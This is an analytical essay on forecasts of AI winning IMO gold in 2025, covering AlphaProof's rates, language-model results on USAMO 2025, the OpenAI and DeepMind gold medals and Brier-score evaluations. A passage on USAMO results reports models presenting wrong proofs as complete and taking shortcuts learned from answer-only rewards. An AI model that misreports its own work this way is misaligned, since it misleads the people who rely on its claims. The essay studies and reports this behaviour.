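Four solutions were enough for gold in 2015, 2017 and 2021, which agrees with Burnham's count of 3 years in 10. The longer record is similar, with a gold threshold of 28 points or less in 7 of the 25 contests from 2000 to 2024. The threshold was exactly 29 in another six, so four solutions often miss gold by one point.

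Christiano's estimate of 10–20%, in a comment on Manifold, was about how often the types of problem he expected machines to solve would be enough for gold, so it is not a lower figure for the same thing. A low gold threshold does not help a machine if the contest has too few problems of those types.

The two figures are compatible. Suppose that Christiano's types could bring gold only in years when four solutions were enough, which is 30% of the time. His estimate would then mean that the contest offered four suitable problems in

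0.10 / 0.30 ≈ 33% to 0.20 / 0.30 ≈ 67%

of those years. Christiano did expect a machine's gold to come most likely in a year with a threshold of 28 or less. He also named 2015 as a good year for machines, and four solutions were enough that year.

### A worked estimate

The success rates let us estimate how often a system like DeepMind's would solve four or five problems. The example below uses AlphaProof's rates and the 84% that Chervonyi and colleagues report for AlphaGeometry 2 on past geometry problems. It assumes that solving one of the six problems does not change the chance of solving another.

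Take first a contest like 2024, with two algebra problems, one in number theory, one in geometry and two in combinatorics. The chance of solving all four problems outside combinatorics is

0.726² × 0.757 × 0.84 ≈ 0.335.

The chance of solving exactly three of them is the sum of the chances of missing only one algebra problem, only the number theory problem or only the geometry problem:

0.2530 + 0.1076 + 0.0638 ≈ 0.424.

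The same method gives a chance of 0.198 for exactly two. The chance of solving both combinatorics problems is 0.203² ≈ 0.041, and the chance of solving at least one is 1 − 0.797² ≈ 0.365.

There are three ways to reach at least four solutions: all four outside combinatorics, three of them and at least one in combinatorics, or two of them and both in combinatorics. Together these give

0.335 + 0.424 × 0.365 + 0.198 × 0.041 ≈ 0.50.

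At least five solutions require all four and at least one in combinatorics, or three and both:

0.335 × 0.365 + 0.424 × 0.041 ≈ 0.14.

Now replace one combinatorics problem with a second geometry problem. The chance of solving all five problems outside combinatorics is 0.335 × 0.84 ≈ 0.282. The chance of solving exactly four is

0.335 × 0.16 + 0.424 × 0.84 ≈ 0.410,

and for exactly three it is 0.234. The chance of at least four solutions in the whole contest is then

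0.282 + 0.410 + 0.234 × 0.203 ≈ 0.74,

and the chance of at least five is

0.282 + 0.410 × 0.203 ≈ 0.36.

The last row of the table combines these figures into a chance of gold, assuming that four solutions are enough in 3 years out of 10 and five are needed in the rest.

| | Two combinatorics, one geometry | One combinatorics, two geometry |
|---|---|---|
| At least four solved | 50% | 74% |
| At least five solved | 14% | 36% |
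| Gold | 25% | 48% |

Changing a single problem from combinatorics to geometry nearly doubles the chance of gold, without any improvement in the system. If 3 years in 10 resemble the first column and the others resemble the second, the overall chance is about

0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 48% ≈ 41%.

A system with these success rates would have been fairly lucky to score 28 in 2024. It had a 64% chance of missing both combinatorics problems, but only about a one-in-three chance of solving all four of the others. On a similar set of problems in 2025, it would have had an even chance of solving four or more.

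### How far to trust the estimate

The weakest assumption is that every problem in a subject is equally hard. The 20.3% is an average over easy and hard combinatorics problems, and 2024 had a fairly hard one and a very hard one. If AlphaProof had no chance with either, five solutions would be impossible, and gold would require all four of the others in a year with a low threshold:

0.3 × 0.335 ≈ 10%.

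An easy combinatorics problem in the P1 or P4 position would make the estimate too low instead.

The assumption of independence matters less. If AlphaProof always either solved both combinatorics problems in the first contest or missed both, the chance of at least four solutions would fall from 50% to 46%, and the chance of at least five would rise from 14% to 15%.

The estimated chance of gold also assumes that the threshold is unrelated to how well the system does. Thresholds are low when students find the problems hard, and 2015, 2017 and 2021 had the three lowest average scores in the table. If machines found those problems hard too, a system would be least likely to solve four problems in the years when four would be enough for gold. The 2015 contest was hard for students but suited machines, which suggests that the connection is loose. Burnham adds that the organizers might try to choose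 problems that are difficult for publicly available AI, though they could not easily test the problems on unreleased systems.

The estimate assumes too much time, because AlphaProof's rates depend on computing budgets that took it days to use in 2024. It also understates progress, because it leaves out a year of DeepMind's work.

Forecasters could not have made this exact calculation before November 2025, when Hubert and colleagues published the rates, but they could have made a rough version on the day of the announcement. Laplace's rule, a standard method for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. AlphaProof had solved three out of three problems in algebra and number theory, which gives 4/5 = 80%, and none out of two in combinatorics, which gives 1/4 = 25%. Google DeepMind had announced a rate of 83% for geometry.

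With these rates, the chance of gold is 33% for a contest with two combinatorics problems and 56% for a contest with one. Five problems are a tiny sample, but the result is close to the estimate from later, much better data. Someone who had looked up the past thresholds in July 2024 could have seen that missing gold by one point left gold in 2025 far from certain.

### What a 70% forecast assumed

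Manifold's traders in 2024 and Burnham in 2025 both put the chance of gold at about 70%. A forecaster starting from the estimate above had to expect substantial progress, an unusually favorable set of problems, or some of both to reach that figure.

For progress in combinatorics alone to be enough, AlphaProof's success rate there would have had to rise from 20% to about 83%, whether the contest had one combinatorics problem or two. If DeepMind had instead halved the failure rate in every subject, the success rates would have been about 86% in algebra, 88% in number theory, 92% in geometry and 60% in combinatorics. The chance of gold would then have been 71% with two combinatorics problems and 82% with one. With only one, cutting the failure rates by a third would have been enough for a 70% chance of gold.

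Halving AlphaProof's remaining failures would have required better training or a new method, because more computing during the contest could not be expected to do it. In Hubert and colleagues' tests, increasing the computing budget 360,000-fold reduced AlphaProof's failures on past IMO problems by only 38%.

Progress in geometry was more encouraging. On Chervonyi and colleagues' set of 50 problems, AlphaGeometry 2 had 65% fewer failures than the first AlphaGeometry. A forecaster who expected a similar improvement from AlphaProof had a reason to go as high as 70%, but geometry has a small stock of standard techniques, and there was no comparable record of progress in combinatorics.

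A Manifold trader had to assume more than Burnham did, because DeepMind also had to enter, finish in time and publish. If the trader gave DeepMind an 80% chance of doing all three, the chance of solving enough problems would have had to be

0.70 / 0.80 ≈ 88%.

If the exam had two combinatorics problems, DeepMind would have had to eliminate about 70% of its systems' failures to reach that figure. But the market's rules allowed any AI to win, so a trader could also attribute part of the 70% probability to a system that worked quite differently from AlphaProof.

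## What language models showed between the two contests

Estimates based on AlphaProof's success rates are useful only if the next serious attempt comes from a similar system. Google DeepMind had already given some reason to doubt that it would on the day of the silver medal, when it reported promising but unscored results from its natural-language experiment with Gemini.

DeepMind's natural-language project was substantial. Thang Luong, who oversaw AlphaGeometry 2, also led this work, and DeepMind thanked eleven people for evaluating the system's output. In the announcement, DeepMind also cautioned that such systems can "hallucinate plausible but incorrect intermediate reasoning steps".

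The Gemini system's score is missing, but it probably solved neither combinatorics problem. A correct solution to either would have raised DeepMind's total to a gold score, and the company would hardly have kept quiet about that. The system could have solved anywhere from none to all four of the other problems.

### o1 and final answers

The first public evidence about language models came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI improved this reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The model did better with more training and with more time to think about each question.

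OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, an exam that helps select students for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. It has 15 questions, and the answer to each is a whole number. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, averaged 12%. The results for o1 depended on how many attempts it made:

- 74% with one attempt per question;
- 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts;
- 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts.

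The last score would have placed o1 among the top 500 students in the United States. But the exam grades only the final number, and OpenAI published no results on proofs. Taking the most common answer works because many attempts can end in the same number. Correct proofs rarely match word for word, so choosing the best of many requires a reliable way to judge them.

OpenAI's programming results also depended on the number of attempts. A version of o1 with extra training scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, around the middle of the human field, with 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000, it scored 362, above the gold threshold. At the IMO, a system writing in prose would have to choose one proof. Christiano's rules for the bet, which he posted on Manifold, allowed it to generate many candidates but submit only one.

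Within minutes of the news about o1 reaching the Lean forum, Jason Rute wrote in van Doorn's *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024) that the model's combination of search and self-improvement resembled what already worked for formal proofs, AlphaProof's field. He wanted to see more tests on mathematics. On Manifold, a trader urged others to try o1, and later o3-mini, on the 2024 IMO problems instead of waiting for July. Another trader expected that the system to win gold "won't be just an LLM" (large language model) and said AlphaProof was very close.

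### The 2025 USA Olympiad

Language models got a proper test of proof-writing in March 2025, when Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025) gave them that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) problems. The USAMO has the same format as the IMO and is of similar difficulty. The models were tested within hours of the problems' release, so they could not have seen the solutions in training.

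Each model attempted each problem four times, with instructions to include every step. The team removed the models' names from the first batch of solutions before grading. Its four judges had all been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two judges independently graded each solution out of 7, with partial credit for significant progress. The USAMO publishes no marking scheme, so the judges wrote their own from solutions they had checked.

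The first version of the study, from 27 March, covered six models, all of which averaged below 5%. The team later added five more. The table gives average scores from the latest version.

| Model | In first version | P1 (of 7) | P4 (of 7) | Total (of 42) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | No | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 24.5% |
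| o3 | No | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 21.7% |
| o4-mini | No | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, original | Yes | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 3.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.9% |
| o1-pro | Yes | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.9% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.1% |

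The first six models did even worse than their averages suggest. Among the seven models that scored below 5%, the only perfect solution was one attempt by Grok 3 at P1. The original six therefore produced no complete solution in

6 models × 6 problems × 4 attempts = 144 attempts.

Under Christiano's rule against partial credit, all of them would have scored zero.

The models also nearly always presented their solutions as complete, even when they were wrong, whereas a student usually knows whether a solution works. The only notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 at P2. Flawed logic was the most common error, and o3-mini often called an essential step "trivial" and skipped it. Most models tried the same wrong approach in all four attempts.

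### Why right answers did not become proofs

When developers train a model on problems with short answers, a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one and reward a match. The program does not check the reasoning, so a model that works out a few small cases, spots a pattern and guesses the rest gets the same reward as one that proves the pattern always holds. Burnham noted for Epoch AI that a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 point out of 7 at the IMO.

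Petrov and colleagues found signs of this training in the solutions. Developers often tell models to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find it, and many models boxed an answer even when the problem asked only for a proof. P5 asked for all positive whole numbers k with a certain property. QwQ-32B worked out that every even number has it, but after further reasoning boxed only 2.

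Training a model by rewarding whole proofs requires a grader, and the models of early 2025 graded poorly. Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini the marking scheme and a correct solution to each problem, then asked it to grade the models' work. It gave its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, while the human judges gave them 0.9. A developer who used such a grader in training would have rewarded many wrong proofs. AlphaProof did not have this problem because Lean checked every step.

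Marcus called the first results "dismal" in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*. The results also weakened the argument that had helped push Manifold's price up in December, when o3 seemed to offer a second route to gold. One trader on Manifold wrote that language models "were never the most likely avenue". Another explained that training on short answers teaches models to take shortcuts, and that the best systems for proofs seemed to be ones like AlphaProof. Christiano had thought similarly, since he mainly worried that a more traditional theorem prover would make him lose the bet.

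The study measured models working without a proof checker, so it was hardly evidence against AlphaProof, even if, as one trader objected, AlphaProof was just a language model with a tree search on top. It was a reason to lower the probability that a model writing in prose would win gold, but how much depended on whether the models' weakness would last.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think

Within two weeks, there was a sign that the low scores might not last. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% on the same problems, at least five times as much as any model in the first version of the paper. A trader on Manifold was suspicious because the result appeared on 2 April, after the problems had become public. Petrov and colleagues list the model as released before the contest, but the date in its full name is 25 March, five days after the second exam paper.

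The scores make it unlikely that Gemini had memorized solutions. It earned nearly all its points on P1 and P4, the two easiest problems, and almost nothing on the other four, whose solutions were just as easy to find online. A more serious weakness of the evaluation is that the judges graded Gemini after the first batch and may have known which model they were grading.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also seemed better at recognizing a bad proof. Burnham tested this in *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader* on the six problems from the 2024 IMO and the six from the 2025 USAMO. He asked the model to say so if it could not find a complete proof. By his own grading, it solved three problems, reported failure on three, and presented wrong proofs of the other six as complete. He then gave it the nine supposedly complete proofs in fresh sessions and asked whether each had significant gaps. It approved all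 three correct proofs and rejected four of the six wrong ones.

The second check raised the share of correct proofs among those it accepted from

3 / 9 ≈ 33% to 3 / 5 = 60%.

For o3-mini, the same check raised the proportion only from 1 in 7 to 1 in 6. Burnham had adjusted his method on these problems, so he also tried it on the 2024 Putnam. Gemini accepted eight of its proofs there, and he thought seven were correct, though he warned that he might have misgraded some. He thought the ability was useful for harder problems, but that coming up with the right ideas was "the harder part by far".

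One of the two wrong proofs that Gemini still accepted was for 2024 P5, the snail puzzle. Gemini found a gap in the proof but rated it as not critical. It also answered 1 instead of 2 on 2024 P6, so it was still well short of AlphaProof on the hardest problem AlphaProof had solved.

In May 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5* announced Deep Think, a mode in which the model considers several hypotheses before it answers. According to Beebom's *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think* (2025), it scored 49.4% on the 2025 USAMO, compared with 34.5% for standard Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second figure is higher than the one from Petrov and colleagues, so Google may have used a newer version or different grading. Of the 42 available points, Deep Think's share comes to

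0.494 × 42 ≈ 20.7 points,

or about as many as three complete solutions.

Google also reported that Deep Think had solved P2, on which none of the eleven models in the study averaged more than half a point. The problem concerns a polynomial P of degree n with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

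The case n = 3, k = 2 shows why this is plausible. If P had three real roots r, s and t, then (x − r)(x − s) = x² − (r + s)x + rs would divide it. One of these coefficients must be zero, and the first and last are not, so r + s = 0. Likewise r + t = 0, so s = t, which is impossible because P has no repeated roots.

For larger k, the zero can be in different places, so a proof needs more care. One of Claude 3.7's attempts had part of a workable idea. It compared two divisors with a zero in the same position and showed that this forces another coefficient to be zero. But it then asserted that all the other coefficients must be zero too, which does not follow, so the proof failed.

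Burnham argued in March that models such as o3-mini already had much of what they needed to solve P2, and that minor improvements might be enough. In Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), he recalled this argument, called P2 "medium-hard", and described Deep Think's success on it as the realization of that potential. His earlier essay for Epoch AI compared the problem in style and difficulty to 2024 P2, which AlphaProof had solved, so a language model had caught up with AlphaProof on at least this kind of problem.

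The evidence for Deep Think was still limited. Google had not released it, and P2 was a single problem from a contest whose solutions had been public for two months. But a forecaster who relied only on the March study would have missed a rise in scores from under 5% to nearly 50% in those two months.

### Burnham's forecasts for language models

Shortly before the 2025 IMO, Burnham gave a 60% chance that at least one language model, most likely Deep Think, would solve three problems and earn a bronze or silver medal. He gave a 5% chance that one would either produce a creative solution or solve P3 or P6.

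He expected models to solve the two easy problems, P1 and P4. If the medium problems, P2 and P5, both resembled 2024 P2, a model could solve four problems in all, but if both resembled the snail puzzle, it might solve only two. He had run o4-mini on the snail puzzle 100 times without getting a correct solution.

Burnham gave no probability of gold for a language model, but his figures imply a limit. Anyone who solves five problems must have solved P3 or P6, so he could not have put the chance of five solutions above 5%. Four solutions are enough in about 3 years out of 10. Even if the rest of his 60% consisted entirely of models that solved four, and leaving partial credit aside, the chance of gold would be at most

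0.05 + 0.55 × 0.30 ≈ 22%.

He gave AlphaProof 70%. In his view, then, a gold medal in 2025 would most likely come from the older kind of system.

### AlphaProof's quiet year

That view depended on a system DeepMind had published almost nothing about since July 2024. This surprised Burnham, because the Putnam and the USAMO had both taken place since then and would have been good opportunities to show progress. He suggested cost and difficulty as possible reasons, and also that DeepMind might have lost interest in a fairly academic project. Its AlphaEvolve system, which writes and improves algorithms, had meanwhile produced new results on some research problems.

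In a footnote, Burnham also mentioned a more hopeful possibility, though he had no direct evidence for it: DeepMind might have used proofs from AlphaProof to help train Deep Think. In that case, the work would have continued inside a language model, and the lack of news about AlphaProof would not mean that DeepMind had stopped making progress in mathematics.

The silence also made his 70% harder to interpret. He suspected that Google would release AlphaProof's results only if they were impressive, but did not know how to adjust for this. Suppose it published every gold but only half of the other results. The chance that a published result was gold would then be

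0.70 / (0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30) ≈ 82%.

Someone betting on gold had to make the opposite adjustment. If there was a 50% chance that DeepMind would enter it and meet the time limit, its chance of winning gold fell to 35%. Adding a separate 5% chance for language models gives

1 − 0.65 × 0.95 ≈ 38%

for a gold by either route, and using the upper limit of 22% instead gives 49%. Manifold's prices in early July, 43–45%, were between the two.

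## The 2025 gold medals and how the forecasts fared

The 2025 IMO took place on Australia's Sunshine Coast, with papers on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved P1 to P5. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same result for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Both companies said their models had written the proofs in ordinary prose within the contest's time limit. Each model scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold, and neither solved P6.

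That threshold was higher than in any of the previous ten years, so a low cutoff didn't help either company. A model that lost one point on P1 to P5 would have missed gold unless it earned the point back on P6.

*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the announcement by Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's work. The model read the official problems and worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing during the attempt. His colleague Noam Brown said that OpenAI had not built the model for the IMO and that the result surprised many of its researchers.

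DeepMind prepared its model more specifically for the contest. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes extra training on proofs and multi-step reasoning. The team also gave the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about IMO problems. During the attempt, the model explored several lines of reasoning in parallel and combined them.

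### Who graded the solutions, and what critics disputed

The IMO's coordinators graded DeepMind's solutions by the same criteria they use for students. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score of 35 and said the graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow. OpenAI instead had three former IMO medallists grade each proof independently, and finalized the scores once all three agreed.

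This difference matters because, as Joseph Myers explained on the Lean community forum in June 2025, a score is properly comparable with a student's only if the graders use the IMO's own marking schemes, which are not public. But the schemes matter most for partial credit, and OpenAI claimed five complete solutions. It also published the proofs, so anyone could look for mistakes. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a round-up of reactions from the week of the announcements, argues that somebody would probably have spotted an error that cost points.

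The proofs were hard to read, though. Ernest Davis, a former Olympiad contestant quoted in the round-up, compared them to an informal talk by an inexperienced speaker who keeps muttering reassurances to himself.

People also argued about when OpenAI should have announced its result, a question of courtesy to the students that doesn't affect the score. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said his company had waited because the IMO Board wanted independent experts to verify the results and the students to receive their acclaim first. Brown replied that OpenAI had spoken to a board member, who asked only that it wait until after the award ceremony. He added that OpenAI had declined an IMO invitation to a Lean version of the contest about two months earlier because it was working in natural language.

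The conditions of the tests are a more serious concern. Dolinar said the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing used, any human involvement and whether the results could be reproduced. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, objected in Scientific American that such models often generate many solutions and submit the one they rate highest. She compared this to several students working separately and handing in only their best answer.

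Terence Tao similarly imagined a team leader who rewrites the problems in a more convenient form, lets six students work together, suggests promising approaches, and quietly withdraws the team if it does badly. Students who might not reliably win bronze under normal rules could reliably win gold with such help. Tao said he would not comment on any company's self-reported result unless it had disclosed its method in advance.

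*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* includes a more specific worry about undisclosed prompts. A prompt for 2025 P4 that contained the number 6 could have given away part of the answer, because every valid starting value in that problem is a multiple of 6. There is no evidence that either company did this, but the solutions alone cannot rule it out.

Generating many candidate solutions would not have broken Christiano's rules for the bet. Undisclosed human help during the contest would have been a much better reason to reject the result.

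### An unusually uneven set of problems

The table gives each problem's subject and how hard it is for people, as rated by Evan Chen, who coaches the United States team. Greg Burnham used these ratings in his follow-up essay for Epoch AI. The last two columns cover Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover. Both systems work in Lean and use a separate program for geometry.

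| 2025 problem | Subject | Difficulty | OpenAI and DeepMind | Aristotle | Seed-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Combinatorics, with some geometry | 5 | Solved | Solved | Solved after the deadline |
| P2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved | Solved | Solved in 2 seconds |
| P3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| P4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| P5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved | Solved | Solved |
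| P6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Unsolved | Unsolved | Unsolved |

In 2025, the models faced five easy or medium problems, rated 25 or lower, and one extremely hard problem, rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems in that time had a rating of 50.

Problem 1 in 2025 was the easiest for students but awkward for machines. It concerns the points (a, b) with positive whole-number coordinates and a + b at most n + 1, which form a triangle with n points on each side. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to find how many of n lines can be sunny if together they cover all the points.

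The triangle has 3(n − 1) points on its border. A line that doesn't run along a side can pass through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n. When n is 4 or more,

3(n − 1) > 2n,

so at least one line must run along a side. Removing that line, which is not sunny, leaves the same problem with n − 1 in place of n. Repeating this reduces everything to n = 3, where the possible numbers of sunny lines are 0, 1 and 3.

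Both language models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove the reduction, which Chen's solution gives in a sentence. Burnham attributes this to the models' lack of spatial intuition.

2025 P3 was much easier than its position suggests. The task is to find the smallest c such that f(n) never exceeds cn for any function f on the positive whole numbers where f(a) always divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a). Setting both a and b to n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. Much of the rest of the proof comes from substituting prime numbers, and the answer is 4. Burnham noted that more than 15% of contestants solved it, a higher share than for any P3 in the previous ten years.

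Problem 6 of the 2025 Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles needed to leave exactly one uncovered square in every row and column of a 2,025 × 2,025 grid. Leaving the diagonal uncovered and filling each row separately takes 2 × 2,025 − 2 = 4,048 tiles. The minimum is 2,112, and proving that no arrangement uses fewer is harder than finding that number. Burnham inferred that no language model found even the number. According to Wei, OpenAI's model recognized that it had no correct solution, whereas the models tested on the USA Olympiad in March had nearly always presented wrong proofs as complete.

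### How the Lean systems did

DeepMind announced no 2025 score for AlphaProof, so the closest available evidence on whether it could have reached gold that year comes from the results of Aristotle and Seed-Prover.

Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system much like AlphaProof. People translated the problem statements into Lean, a language model proposed candidate answers, and a network guided a search for proofs. Aristotle also trained on its own attempts at the contest problems. The network had more than 200 billion parameters, over 60 times as many as AlphaProof's.

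The main addition was a planning stage in ordinary language. A language model drafts an informal proof, breaks it into small intermediate results and translates each into Lean. The search then tries to prove them, and the model revises the plan if the main theorem remains unproved. One draft for 2025 P4 treated a sequence that decreases at some point as one that keeps decreasing. The system fixed the mistake while translating the argument into Lean, which would have rejected a proof with that gap.

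ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a different method, in which the model writes a whole proof and corrects it with feedback from Lean, rather than building it one command at a time. For the hardest problems, the model begins with about 5,000 guesses about useful facts, tries to prove or disprove each, and uses the best of the proven ones in the main proof. This can take days. People translated the problem statements here too.

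The IMO required companies to submit their proofs by 18 July, three days after the first paper. By then, ByteDance's Seed-Prover had solved four problems for 28 points, the same score as DeepMind's systems in 2024. It solved Problem 1, the easiest for students, last and after the deadline, which fits its weakness in combinatorics. On past IMO problems, it proved 72 of 85 in algebra and 42 of 55 in number theory, but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics.

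Harmonic published correct Lean proofs of P1 to P5 on 28 July, which showed that a system working in Lean could earn a gold score on these problems. But both companies' systems needed days, according to Scientific American, so neither result would have met Christiano's time limit.

AlphaProof's published success rates suggest that it would have needed some improvement. Even a system that was certain to solve 2025 P1 would have had only a

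0.84 × 0.757² × 0.726 ≈ 35%

chance of solving P2 to P5 at the average rates for geometry, number theory and algebra. This is probably too pessimistic, because those averages include harder problems. Aristotle's result makes it plausible that a stronger AlphaProof could have solved all five, though not that it could have done so within nine hours.

### What publicly available models could do

MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, gave the 2025 problems to models that the companies had already released. *AI for Mathematics* (Gadgil, 2025) reports its verdict as "Not Even Bronze". Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 31%, or about 13 points, while Grok 4 scored 11.9%, or about 5 points. The scores were this low even though each model produced 32 solutions and judged them against one another before submitting one. The paper *MathArena* (2025), which includes GPT-5 among the models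 tested, still reports scores below 40% on this contest.

Accounts differ on whether any of these models solved a problem completely. Riehl wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro and four others produced no fully correct solution. Burnham, whose account is more specific, wrote that Gemini solved P3 in the best of its four attempts and earned substantial partial credit on P4 and P5. Both agree that the public models were far from gold.

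Some of the gap may have come from how people used the models. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 repeatedly check and correct their solutions. If their claim of a gold-level result is right, models released before the contest already had much of the necessary ability. But Huang and Yang ran their test after the problems were public, and Burnham noted in August that nobody had independently verified the claim for Gemini.

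### How the questions resolved

According to comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Manifold's main market jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement and later resolved "Yes" with Christiano's confirmation. The market on IMO 2025 alone should have resolved the same way under its rules, because DeepMind's officially graded result met the time limit and came out a month before the deadline.

Yudkowsky therefore won the bet and his one bit of credit. But Christiano was right about the hardest problem. P6 was the hardest in 2025 under his rule, and no AI solved it, so the event he had given a 4% chance did not happen.

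Before the bet, Christiano had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid acceleration in AI progress, from 30% to 50%. He planned a smaller change if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, as happened in 2025. One of his reasons was that he expected a gold medal to be evidence that engineering effort mattered more than smooth improvement from scaling up machine learning, but OpenAI attributed its success largely to general training methods and more computing.

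Another Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), had stricter conditions and resolved "No" on 29 July.

Polymarket's question also appears to have resolved "No". The latest trades on Struct priced "Yes" at 0.1 cents and "No" at 99.9 cents, although Struct does not show the formal resolution. The question depended on the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO prize, and OpenAI's and DeepMind's models had won neither, so traders could be almost certain of "No" months after both companies had reported gold scores. Polymarket asked the question again for 2026 and used the same two sources to decide it, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*.

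The round-up also reproduces a list of median predicted dates for an AI gold medal. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. The 2026 date matches Metaculus's forecast for an open-source AI, so the list probably comes from that question. If so, the July 2025 results did not resolve the question, because both winning models were closed.

### Scoring the forecasts

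The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened. Yudkowsky's score is therefore (1 − 0.16)² ≈ 0.71. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

| Forecast of gold by 2025 | When | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 2021–2022 | 8% | 0.85 |
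| Domain experts in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 2021–2022 | 16% | 0.71 |
| Manifold, main market | Early 2022 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Manifold, main market | 25 July 2024 | 69% | 0.10 |
| Manifold, main market | September–October 2024 | About 70% | 0.09 |
| Manifold, main market | February 2025 | About 91% | 0.01 |
| Manifold, main market | About 12 July 2025 | 45% | 0.30 |

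When an event happens, the highest forecast gets the best score. The table therefore just ranks the forecasts by probability, and someone who had said 100% without thinking would have come first. Only a record of many forecasts, including some about events that did not happen, can show whether a person gives high probabilities to the right things.

Suppose that the true chance of gold just before the contest was 45%. A forecaster who said 45% would average

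0.45 × 0.3025 + 0.55 × 0.2025 ≈ 0.25

over many such events, while one who always said 70% would average

0.45 × 0.09 + 0.55 × 0.49 ≈ 0.31.

The first forecaster is better but still scores worse whenever the event happens, which is 45% of the time. The gold medal is therefore weak evidence that Manifold's traders understood the situation better at 70% than at 45%. In terms of the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet, it favours the higher forecast by log₂(0.70 / 0.45) ≈ 0.64 bits. Someone who trusted both forecasts equally beforehand would now give the higher one a weight of about 61%.

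Nearly all the early forecasts were low, which is more informative, but they were not independent, because everyone was looking at the same slow progress in theorem proving. Wei was also too pessimistic. He recalled forecasting in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH, a collection of school competition problems, by July 2025, and thinking everyone else was too optimistic.

Mikhail Samin, who had bet on an AI gold medal in 2023, said after the results that the markets had been "incredibly underpriced", especially during the past year. The outcome supports him, but traders outside OpenAI could not have known about a result that surprised people inside it. Some of their doubts were about whether any company would enter and publish. Those doubts were reasonable in early July, though wrong.

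The scores also don't measure whether a forecaster's reasoning was right. Many optimists had expected a successor to AlphaProof to win gold. The markets counted any AI, so people who bought "yes" because of AlphaProof were paid even though the gold came in a way they had not predicted.

### Burnham's forecasts and his second essay

In Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, on the condition that DeepMind released its results. DeepMind never released them, and Gemini is a different system, so Gemini's gold medal did not test the forecast. Counting that medal as a success would give Burnham a Brier score of 0.09 and make his forecast look like one of the best.

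Aristotle's result offers some indirect support for Burnham's view. He thought a system like AlphaProof could win gold by persistence, however long it took, if the contest had at most one hard combinatorics problem. The 2025 contest had one such problem, and Aristotle solved the other five. But Aristotle came from another company and used a far larger network than AlphaProof, so its result can't establish what AlphaProof would have done.

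His forecasts for language models had mixed results. He gave 60% to at least one model solving three problems, which scores 0.16 if solving more than three counts. He gave 5% to a language model solving P3 or P6 or finding a creative solution. Both winning models solved P3, so that forecast scores 0.90. His figures also implied at most about a 22% chance of gold for a language model, which scores no better than 0.61.

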